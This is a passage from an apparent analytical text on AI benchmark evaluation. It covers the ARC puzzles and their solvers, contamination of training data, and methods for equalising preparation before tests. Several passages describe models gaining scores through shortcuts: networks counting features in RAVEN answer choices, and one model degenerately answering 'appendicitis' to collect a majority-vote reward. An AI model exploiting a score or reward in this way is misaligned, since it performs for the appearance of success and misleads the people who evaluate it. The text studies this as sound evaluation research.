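Later solvers learned from examples instead. In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues published RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in the same style, each with eight answer choices, and neural networks soon did better on it than people. Sheng Hu and colleagues (2021) then trained a network on the answer choices alone, and it picked the right answer more than 90% of the time. The software behind RAVEN had made each wrong answer by changing one feature of the right one. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the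 wrong ones might include a small black triangle, a large white triangle and a large black circle. A network can find the right answer by picking the most common size, colour and shape. When Hu and colleagues generated the wrong answers in another way, a network trained only on the answer choices did little better than chance.

The designers wanted their networks to reason, and nobody programmed them to count features instead. But training changes a network in whatever way raises its score, and counting features was easier to learn than working out the pattern. A developer can therefore unintentionally build a system that scores high without the ability the test is meant to measure.

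### The ARC puzzles and their first solvers

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to resist both hand-written routines and shortcuts of this kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which some rule turns an input grid into an output grid. In a simple invented example, every input contains several shapes and the output keeps only the largest. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test taker works out the rule and has two attempts to produce the output grid for a new input, with no answer choices to compare. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official scores come from unpublished puzzles.

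People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the original 2019 set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each of its puzzles, and at least two solved it, so every puzzle is solvable, though an average person would not necessarily get full marks. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games.

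The first public competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The winner, Johan Wind, used program search. Wind wrote more than a hundred simple operations on grids, such as cropping, mirroring and filling in a shape. For each puzzle, the program tried huge numbers of short sequences of these operations, kept the ones that turned every example input into its output, and ran them on the new input. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Wind had chosen the operations after studying the published puzzles, so they were specific to the test. The search method would work with any list of operations, but someone would have to write the list first.

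This was a more serious achievement than Sanghi and Dowe's, because no routine in the program solved any particular puzzle and the search had to find a new combination each time. It also exposed a weakness in the test, because most people would not count trying every short combination as reasoning. The organisers later found that the 2020 entries had together solved about half of the hidden puzzles, mostly by this kind of brute force.

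ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the contests, held its first in 2024. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), entries had 12 hours to attempt 100 hidden puzzles on a single graphics processor, without internet access. The foundation offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Nobody did, but the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest (ARC Prize, 2024). The top-scoring team, MindsAI, was ineligible because it kept its code private, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

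Both teams used test-time training, in which the model keeps learning during the test. For each puzzle, the program makes many more example pairs by rotating the given grids, mirroring them and swapping colours. It briefly trains the model on these to fit its weights to that one puzzle, then has it solve the puzzle. The ARChitects started from an ordinary open language model and first trained it on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. That practice was specific to the test. So were the rotations, which work because turning an ARC puzzle on its side usually leaves the rule intact, while turning a chess position would ruin it. Training on the examples in the question is a much more general idea. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second set of puzzles, notes that all the top teams of 2024 adapted their systems during the test in some way, and treats this as progress towards more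 flexible reasoning.

### How developers cover hidden items

Keeping puzzles secret stops developers from copying the answers, but they can still prepare for that kind of puzzle. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, with a score of 24.03%. It built on the ARChitects' method and added synthetic data (puzzles generated by software in the style of the real ones). The leading entries that year needed hundreds of thousands of these examples. NVARC used them to train a small language model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). NVIDIA presented the result as a breakthrough in economical reasoning.

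The winning entry cost only $0.20 per puzzle to run in the contest, but this figure leaves out the cost of generating the practice puzzles and training on them beforehand. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account what a system starts with, so this preparation should lower the model's intelligence rating even though it raised its score.

Practice on generated puzzles can prepare a model for hidden ones, as a simplified calculation shows. If every rule is a sequence of three operations chosen from 50, there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible rules. A developer who generates 200,000 puzzles at random will produce each rule 1.6 times on average, and about 80% of the rules will appear at least once. Even if the organisers keep their test puzzles secret, the developer's model will have practised most of the rules in them. If the rules have four steps, there are 6.25 million of them,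 and the same 200,000 puzzles cover only about 3%. The model will then face mostly rules it hasn't practised, although practice with the operations will still help. This may partly explain why scores fell so sharply when the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2.

People made the real ARC puzzles by hand and tried to vary them, so the puzzles do not come from a fixed list of operations, but they still have a lot in common. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 critique, argues that all ARC puzzles share one very specific structure, because each has a single correct solution and requires the simplest rule that can be built from a given set of basic ideas. It adds that the list of ideas Chollet published was incomplete, because some puzzles also need logical operations such as AND and OR. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about a small network built for the puzzles,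 Vakde observes that every concept needed for the public evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

That overlap was deliberate. The training puzzles are meant to introduce all the basic ideas so that nobody fails for lack of one, and a fair test arguably needs something like them. Developers can also use these puzzles to work out what to generate. Chollet and colleagues wrote in their 2025 report that it should be impossible to prepare for any of the puzzles in advance, but they acknowledged that a system can now overfit even a well-designed hidden test if the public and private puzzles are too similar. Overfitting usually means memorising the training examples, but here it means becoming good at puzzles very similar to them, which is harder to detect because the system is solving puzzles it has never seen.

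Some purpose-built systems don't train on practice puzzles. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle as an untrained network with 76,000 parameters and learns only from that puzzle, by looking for the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu prepared it for the test by designing the network around coloured grids. It is hard to tell from NVARC's higher score alone whether its system was the better learner, because that system started each puzzle with far more preparation, while CompressARC had only two or three examples to learn from.

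### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

Developers of general models may also prepare them for ARC, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, a general model from Google, it sent each grid as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or that the digits stood for colours. Yet the model's written reasoning contained "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC's displays use for those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that Gemini's training data must have contained so much ARC material that the model could recognise the puzzles from their layout.

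The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Assigning ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these right once in 90 attempts on average. The colours are also unlikely to come from the best-known alternative, the code for coloured text on computer terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The match is therefore strong evidence that Gemini's training data included material from ARC.

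Gemini's knowledge of ARC's colour code is weak evidence about why it scored well. The code appears in papers, forum posts and software about ARC, so a model could learn it without practising on a single puzzle. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal any puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues think this familiarity helps models, but they say they can't measure how much, or tell whether it was accidental or intentional. They also credit the new reasoning models with a real ability to adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know.

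Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same puzzles with the digits shuffled or replaced by letters. If the score dropped, part of the original score must have depended on the familiar notation. Practice could still explain a score that did not drop, because the model might recognise a familiar rule in unfamiliar notation.

### The results of December 2026

A year after NVARC's 24%, the best contest entries scored almost as well as people. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen's system ran offline and won the first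 ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

General models had already done slightly better on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists scores of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is loose because the foundation does not test commercial models on the fully private puzzles it uses for the contest. The contest entries also had much less computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes them as "purpose-built, efficient methods" and puts their budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

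Lower down the scale, the order of the scores is a poor guide to general ability. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that got 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In the table of general models, Reflection's Beam 1.0 has 23.5% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 1.9%, both from October 2026. A network that small is very unlikely to be able to hold a conversation or write working software, as general models routinely do. Even a program with no neural network can beat some of them on these puzzles. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that AlexNot, which searches for short programs much as Wind's entry did, scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle.

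The leading entries of 2026 are harder to classify. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which use different items from the final ranking. Its main parts are general-purpose. The model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, and it runs inside Codex, software made for programming agents. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the agent separately write and test small programs that transform the grids. A further step, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out, much as a programmer might when looking for a fault in unfamiliar software.

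Other parts were specific to the contest. To fit the model onto the hardware the contest allowed, the team removed some of its components and stored the rest with less precision. These changes have little to do with reasoning about grids, but they could have made the model narrower if other tasks need the removed components. The team also recorded its agents at work so it could train on the recordings, and one of its chosen submissions in each competition used weights improved by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Frieder says that the team did not train any weights on the test games. But training agents on the kind of work a test requires is still preparation for it, even when the test items stay hidden.

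Frieder concludes that the scores came from many complementary choices rather than any single component, so the total does not show how much of it was general. Finding out requires removing the test-specific parts one at a time and measuring the score that remains. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 contest did some of this in the first half of 2026. ARC Prize (2026), describing the leaders in June, reports that the second-placed entry had hard-coded rules for where to click, which its author could switch on and off to measure their effect. The third-placed entry got its best score with all of its extra machinery switched off. Tufa Labs, which was leading, found that hand-built tools hurt its model's performance, and attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the game.

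In 2020, nearly everything useful in the winning entry was specific to ARC. By 2026, some of the best entries were general models with fairly little software added. These entries were still built for the test, but that no longer implies that a system lacks the ability, as it did for Sanghi and Dowe's program.

### Achievement and intelligence

In *Defining Intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence, in both people and machines, as the maximal capacity to reach novel goals. Doing well at something one has trained for is achievement, or expertise if the training was long and specialised. Developers usually train a system on many examples of a task and then test it on more of the same, and Gignac and Szodorai argue that this produces artificial achievement rather than artificial intelligence. On this view, NVARC's 24% and most high benchmark scores would count as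 achievement.

People's test scores also depend on training. Vocabulary is learned, yet it is one of the parts of an IQ test that best predict the total score. People who grow up in the same country meet roughly the same words, and those who learn quickly remember more of them, so the size of a person's vocabulary reflects how well that person learns. A rule that excluded every trained skill would exclude vocabulary tests and most others, so it can't be right. A large difference in training is what makes a comparison misleading, as in the arithmetic with the two standard deviations.

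Training can also make a person's test score misleading. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, followed a student who practised repeating strings of random digits, a standard item in IQ tests. At first the student could repeat about seven, like most people. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, the student could repeat 79. The student was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. When the researchers switched to letters, the student was back to about six.

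The student's recall of seventy-nine digits showed a real skill, but the results with letters showed that it was narrow. The same score from someone who had never practised would suggest an astonishing memory. For both people and machines, a trained skill can be treated as evidence of a broader ability to the extent that it carries over to something the training did not cover.

The distinction between achievement and intelligence is less useful when a goal is only partly novel, as is usual with ARC. Each hidden puzzle has a rule the system may never have seen, but the grids, the colours and the kind of question are familiar. Gignac and Szodorai don't specify in their definition how much of a task has to be new. Calling the 91.25% either achievement or intelligence would hide this partial novelty, and it seems better to ask how far the performance extends. A tester could try puzzles whose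 rules need an idea missing from the published ones, then puzzles without grids, and then tasks that are not puzzles at all. A tester could also even out the training by preparing every system for the test before comparing them.

### When a method carries over

Organisers and entrants can accept most of this and still defend the contests. ARC Prize says it exists to inspire new ideas, and it makes winners publish their code so others can use it. On this view, it matters little whether the winning entry is intelligent, as long as its method proves useful elsewhere.

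After building AlexNot for the ARC puzzles, Case and Danger made a version that rediscovers known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters that improves its answer in repeated passes, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Networks with the same design also learned to solve difficult sudokus and mazes. In late 2025 the company Poetiq wrote software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its own answers, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar gain when it used the same software with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

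These cases are evidence that the methods are general, but not that the systems are. The Tiny Recursive Model needed separate training for sudoku, and the network that solves ARC puzzles can't solve a sudoku. Case and Danger had to write a new version of their program for equations. Poetiq's software was used with another model, but on the same puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues say the software of this kind that they had seen was specific to its domain. In each case a person recognised that the method might work on a new problem and adapted it. If general ability extends to tasks that nobody designed the system for, most of that ability here came from the researchers.

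Frieder's entry would be a better candidate, because its base model could write software before the contest. A tester could give ordinary programming tasks to both the original model and the version that scored 87.22, which lacks some of the original's components and had extra training. If the two did about equally well, the changes made for the contest took away little of the model's general ability. If the contest version did much worse, those changes made it better at ARC but weaker overall.

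## Comparing systems that have had different preparation

Some entries in the ARC contests were trained on hundreds of thousands of generated puzzles, while other systems on the same leaderboards may have been trained on very few. Many people would call such a ranking unfair. How to make it fair depends on what the comparison should hold equal. Organisers could treat every system the same way during the test or give every system the same preparation beforehand. They could also let each developer show its system at its best, or allow every developer the same money, computation and human effort.

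### Four comparisons with four winners

Suppose four systems take the imagined reasoning test. The first two are the purpose-built program that scored 90 and the chatbot that scored 70. The third is a base model, which is a language model trained to continue text but not yet trained to answer questions. The fourth is an agent that writes and checks a small program for every puzzle, which costs several thousand dollars over the whole test.

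| | Same treatment | Same preparation | Each at its best | Same resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built program | **90** | 90 | 91 | 40 |
| Chatbot | 70 | 80 | 88 | **72** |
| Base model | 25 | **93** | 94 | 60 |
| Agent | 80 | 84 | **98** | 55 |

Under the same treatment, all four systems get identical instructions and one attempt at each puzzle. Under the same preparation, each system first trains on the same 1,000 practice puzzles. The program doesn't improve because its author has already used them, but the base model learns the answer format and moves into first place. When each system is at its best, its developers choose the training, the instructions and the number of attempts. In the last column, each developer has a total budget of $500, including wages. This covers about a day of work by the program's author and a fraction of the agent's usual work, so the chatbot comes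 first.

Most benchmarks test every system in the same way, which is easy to check but controls only the test session. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes this problem for a simulated world in which artificial agents attempt tasks taken from animal psychology. Entrants design their own training, so if two agents learned by different algorithms on different curricula, a difference in their success rates reflects the combined effect of both. Psychologists who compare species have the same difficulty, so before crediting an animal with an ability, they consider its evolutionary history, its earlier training and how well it knows the apparatus.

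Comparing systems on equal resources requires deciding which resources count. The ARC contest limits the cost of running an entry but not the cost of training it. Large companies can spend far more on the test itself. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high ARC-AGI score.

### Opportunity to learn and coaching

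Unequal preparation is an old problem in schools, and educational testers use "opportunity to learn" to mean the chance that test takers have had to learn what a test covers. In the late 1970s, Florida began requiring students to pass a test of basic literacy and arithmetic to get a high school diploma, and a group of students sued. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not withhold diplomas unless it showed that its schools taught the material.

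The students' complaint could be fair even if their scores were accurate. A student who was never taught percentages may be unable to calculate one, but a low score is poor evidence that the student couldn't learn to. Similarly, the base model's 25 accurately measures how many puzzles it solves today, but is misleading if taken to show that the model lacks whatever the puzzles require.

Coaching is teaching aimed at a particular test. Algebra lessons can justifiably raise a mathematics score by making the student better at mathematics. Explaining how to fill in the answer sheet makes the score more accurate, because the test isn't meant to measure that skill. But teaching students to guess the longest answer when they are stuck raises the score without improving their mathematics. Developers' preparation of AI systems can combine all three kinds of coaching, so adjusting scores to remove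 every effect of preparation would also remove some gains in ability.

Researchers can measure what training does to an open AI model by copying the model, training one copy and comparing the two. The effect of coaching on students is harder to measure, because students who pay for coaching differ from those who don't.

### Tasks nobody has prepared for

One way to equalise preparation is to test the systems on tasks that are new to all of them. Benchmark makers usually try to do this by writing new questions or keeping the questions secret, but developers can still train their models on similar ones, as they did for the ARC contests.

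*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines training on the test task as using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, without including the test's own items. For example, developers may mix questions and answers into the text a model first learns from, or choose that text by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. The paper treats these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and examines how they affect comparisons between models.

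In their main study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports begin to mention such practices around that time. They compared the older and newer models while controlling for the amount of computation used in the original training.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced the tests on its leaderboard in June 2024, partly because models might have been trained on the old ones. Its staff thought two of the new tests were safe from leaks, GPQA because access to it was restricted and MuSR, a reasoning test, because it was recent. The newer models still led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR. Scores on both tests varied little, so these leads were 14.5% and 12.1% of the gap between the best and worst models. Once every model had been trained on other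 multiple-choice questions, the leads fell to 0.2 and 0.0 points. The newer models had probably led because they had already been trained for this kind of test.

A task is new in the sense needed here only if both its items and the kind of task are new. Such tasks are difficult to invent and do not stay new for long, because developers can start preparing for them once the organisers publish examples. A task can also be new to every system but newer to some than to others. For example, a game about keys and locked doors will be less new to a model trained on thousands of video game guides than to one trained on legal documents.

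Organisers who can't find such tasks can at least choose a scoring rule that makes preparation less effective. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 tasks with scores for 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when models were ranked by average score and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate, which is the share of rival models beaten on each task, averaged over the tasks. A huge lead on one task can raise a model's average score a good deal, but it adds no more to the win rate than a narrow lead over every rival. The calculation assumes that training on one task leaves the scores on the others unchanged. Practice often carries over between similar tests, so a developer may need to train on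 fewer tasks.

### Training every model on the task first

The opposite solution is to give every model plenty of preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The study's main results are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal computation, the newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, continuing their training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. After three passes through the examples,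 the gap on both tests shrank to about half a point, too little to distinguish from zero.

After the training, newer models no longer had an extra advantage over older ones. This result would mean little if every model had reached the top of the scale, but their scores still differed widely, and the amount of computation in their original training predicted those scores even better than before.

To check the method, the researchers created unequal preparation themselves by training one copy of each older model on the practice data. The trained copies beat the untrained ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real lead. When both sets of copies had further training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test. Unequal practice can therefore produce a lead of that size, and equal practice can remove it. This does not establish that the newer models'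 lead arose in this way, but a change of answer format also suggests it did. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability a model assigned to each answer, without lettered options, the newer models led by only 0.8 points, so they apparently did not know much more than the older ones.

Unequal practice can also hide what a model could learn. No model in the Pythia family did better than guessing on MMLU or GSM8K, so the family looked much weaker than a newer one, Qwen 1.5. After both families had the same practice, their scores followed nearly the same curve. Before this practice, the only older models starting to beat chance on MMLU were about as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice examples, models the size of the 410-million-parameter Pythia also did.

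The method assumes that extra practice no longer helps a model much once it has already practised a great deal. Otherwise, that model will keep its lead. The practice examples must also resemble the test closely enough. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, equal practice reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the practice questions had four options. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, equal practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant.

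*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, found less sign of a problem. It tested whether models looked more capable on benchmarks that developers had optimised for than on others, and found no statistically significant difference. The two results are compatible, because practice with multiple-choice questions in general would help on both groups of benchmarks, and a comparison between the groups could easily miss the effect.

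### Rankings before and after equal training

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, removing it should make the rankings from different tests agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this prediction with 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 trained models. For each one, they tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and tested it on the benchmark.

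They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs of models before the training and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes were for benchmarks that had looked like outliers. The average tau between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

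Among base models, this agreement does not appear to come only from fine-tuning making the models alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model, before they fine-tuned it, predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, that ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78, so much of the later order was already present before fine-tuning. For models that developers had already taught to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51.

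Model size may explain much of the agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models usually learn more from the same training. A ranking that mostly follows size will be consistent, but it won't help much in choosing between two models of the same size. The researchers also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and another whose ranking conflicted with nearly all the others. They had reasons, such as an odd prompt in the last case, but the average of 0.76 covers only tests on which the method worked.

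Scores after equal training also measure a model's potential rather than its present performance. The base model that scores 93 after practice solves only 25 puzzles before it, so the 93 is no use to a company that needs the model to work immediately. Zhang and colleagues distinguish potential from present performance and recommend reporting both. Potential matters most to people who intend to adapt a model anyway. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that base models' scores on common knowledge tests correlated only weakly with how well they handled health questions after further training.

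*No Second Run* (2026) reports a similar problem within a single model. The developers of a language model saved 23 snapshots of it during its long initial training and fine-tuned each one in mathematics, science, code and following instructions. The fine-tuning was the same within each of two groups, the 13 earlier snapshots and the ten later ones. Ranks before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.80 in the earlier group, where the snapshot in sixth place moved to first, and at only 0.44 in the later group. Some of the change in rank may be noise or a difference between tests, since the later group's scores before fine-tuning lay within about 1.2 points of each other and the developers used other benchmarks afterwards. But the average score before fine-tuning stopped rising for long stretches while the average after fine-tuning kept rising, so developers who looked only at scores before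 fine-tuning might have stopped the initial training too soon.

Holding preparation equal still leaves open how much of it to give. The developers of that model found that scores usually rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data:

score = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here N is the amount of data, N₀ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the score at that point, and k is the gain for every tenfold increase in data. Suppose model A has b = 50 and k = 5, model B has b = 40 and k = 15, and N₀ is 1,000 examples. A leads by 10 points after 1,000 examples, both score 55 after 10,000, and B leads by 10 after 100,000, even though the models have had equal preparation in each comparison. To reach a score of 60, A needs 100,000 examples and B needs about 22,000. Comparing how much data each model needs to reach the same score is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence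 as efficient learning, but it does not account for what a model knew at the start.

### Equal training without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute can greatly affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. In March 2026 they proposed a method that needs only one question with a known answer.

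The method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model practises on the single question until it has learned the form of the task. In the second, it works on the benchmark's questions without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question 32 times and is rewarded for each attempt that gives the most common answer, which is treated as correct. The researchers then score the model against the real answers.

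Across a range of open models, the correlation between the rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. To check whether training on a test's own questions, without the answers, gives models an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models did almost as well on the half they had not seen. The method is also faster than ordinary fine-tuning. For a small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as running the test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning.

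Several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that researchers had fine-tuned to reason better beat the original by an average of 27 points in published results. After every model had gone through the two stages, the average gap nearly vanished, though models trained on the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

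This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because hundreds of fine-tuning steps had changed the original model before it took the test. The two stages may have taught it the same reasoning that the published methods had taught the other models, in which case the gap would close even if the gains were real. Familiarity is the likelier explanation, because one labelled question cannot teach much mathematics and rewarding the majority answer mainly reinforces what a model already tends to get right. Still, the safer conclusion is that the gains were easy to reproduce. Some of the change may also be due to different test conditions, since the earlier scores came from other papers.

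Wang and Heckel also tried the method on a clinical diagnosis benchmark that has no training set. Gemma-3-1B, a small general model, improved from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors, although the doctors had not practised on the benchmark's own cases. The method failed completely for one small model when the researchers skipped the labelled question. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because an answer always earns the reward when all attempts agree on it. Majority voting also does not suit programming tasks, where many different programs can be correct and the most common one can be wrong.

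### Where equal training is impossible or self-defeating

Companies often do not give testers the access that fine-tuning requires. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a commercial provider does not easily allow fine-tuning, the fault lies with the provider. That may be right, but it leaves those models out of the comparison. The problem extends beyond chatbots. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked at the five best pre-trained models on a time-series forecasting leaderboard in April 2026 and found that only two were both available for fine-tuning and free of leaked test data. With closed models, testers can put a few worked examples in the prompt, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this a much weaker form of preparation.

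Some narrow systems can't use the same training. A chess engine learns nothing from 100,000 questions in English, and a program made of hand-written routines doesn't learn from examples. The nearest equivalent for the program would be to hold resources equal, by giving its author more time and paying for the same number of hours of work on every other system.

Equal training causes a more serious problem when a test is meant to measure how a system copes with something new. If organisers trained every entrant on the same 200,000 generated ARC puzzles, preparation would be more equal, but the puzzles would be familiar to every entrant. The scores would show how well each system does after long practice, which Chollet wanted to avoid measuring. Equal training is better suited to tests of knowledge or school mathematics, because those tests are not meant to measure how a system copes with unfamiliar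 questions.

Testers can partly avoid this conflict by giving every system the same short experience and then changing the task. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for practice and five for the test. The practice tasks in a group each follow some of the rules of a shared business environment, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. If the practice tasks demonstrated the whole procedure, an agent could improve by copying it. If they were unrelated to the test, a failure to improve would not show that the agent cannot learn. An agent that keeps notes can take this kind of test even when only the model's developer can retrain it.

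### Which comparison suits which claim

A buyer who wants to know which system will do a job better next month should test all of them under the conditions of that job. If the buyer would normally adjust the instructions or pay for several attempts, the test should allow the same for each system, up to the buyer's budget. The buyer doesn't need to correct for differences in preparation as long as the test tasks are a good sample of the job, because good preparation benefits the buyer whatever its source. A developer choosing a base model to adapt should give all the candidates the same training, in about the amount planned for the final product, since the ranking of models A and B reverses between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples.

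Researchers should test a system at its best before claiming that it *cannot* do something, because a failure under standard instructions may only show that the system was unprepared. Those who say that one method is more efficient than another should give both equal resources, counting those used in preparation. The ARC contest's limit on running costs therefore supports claims about how cheaply a finished entry solves puzzles, but not about how cheaply anyone could build it.

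The best of these options for testing general ability is to use tasks that are new to the systems and their developers. Giving the systems equal training can supplement such a test by showing how quickly each one learns, but it can't replace the test, because a system that does well after 100,000 examples may still fail at a task for which no examples exist.

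## Instructions, formats and goals that hide what a system can do

In the imagined reasoning test, the base model solved only 25 of the 100 puzzles before practice, but it may not have attempted some of the others. Puzzles in books tend to come in groups, so after reading one, a base model may simply continue the text with another, which a tester would mark as a wrong answer. Psychologists who study animals and infants have a similar problem, because they can't explain to their subjects what a test is for.

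### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists use Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" by accident or get lost in a long sentence with nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their memory and attention are limited. When the same people fail to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

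Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take as much care when testing machines as they do with infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that needs no hand control, showing infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, so they apparently did expect objects to fall.

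Firestone describes three ways of matching the conditions for people and machines. The first is to give the machine a human limitation. An image-recognition network receives the exact value of every pixel, while people see a screen through imperfect eyes. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it a dog, although people see no difference, and critics took this as proof that networks process images quite differently from people. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, only larger changes made them mislabel the image, and people who briefly saw a cat altered this way also tended to call it a dog.

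Tests can also give people the same limitation as a machine. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Comparing people and networks fairly sometimes requires giving them different versions of a task. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks seemed to get worse only gradually when researchers used patches chosen by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. These results do not establish that networks see as people do, but they make the original experiments poor evidence that networks see differently.

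### How an irrelevant demand changes a score

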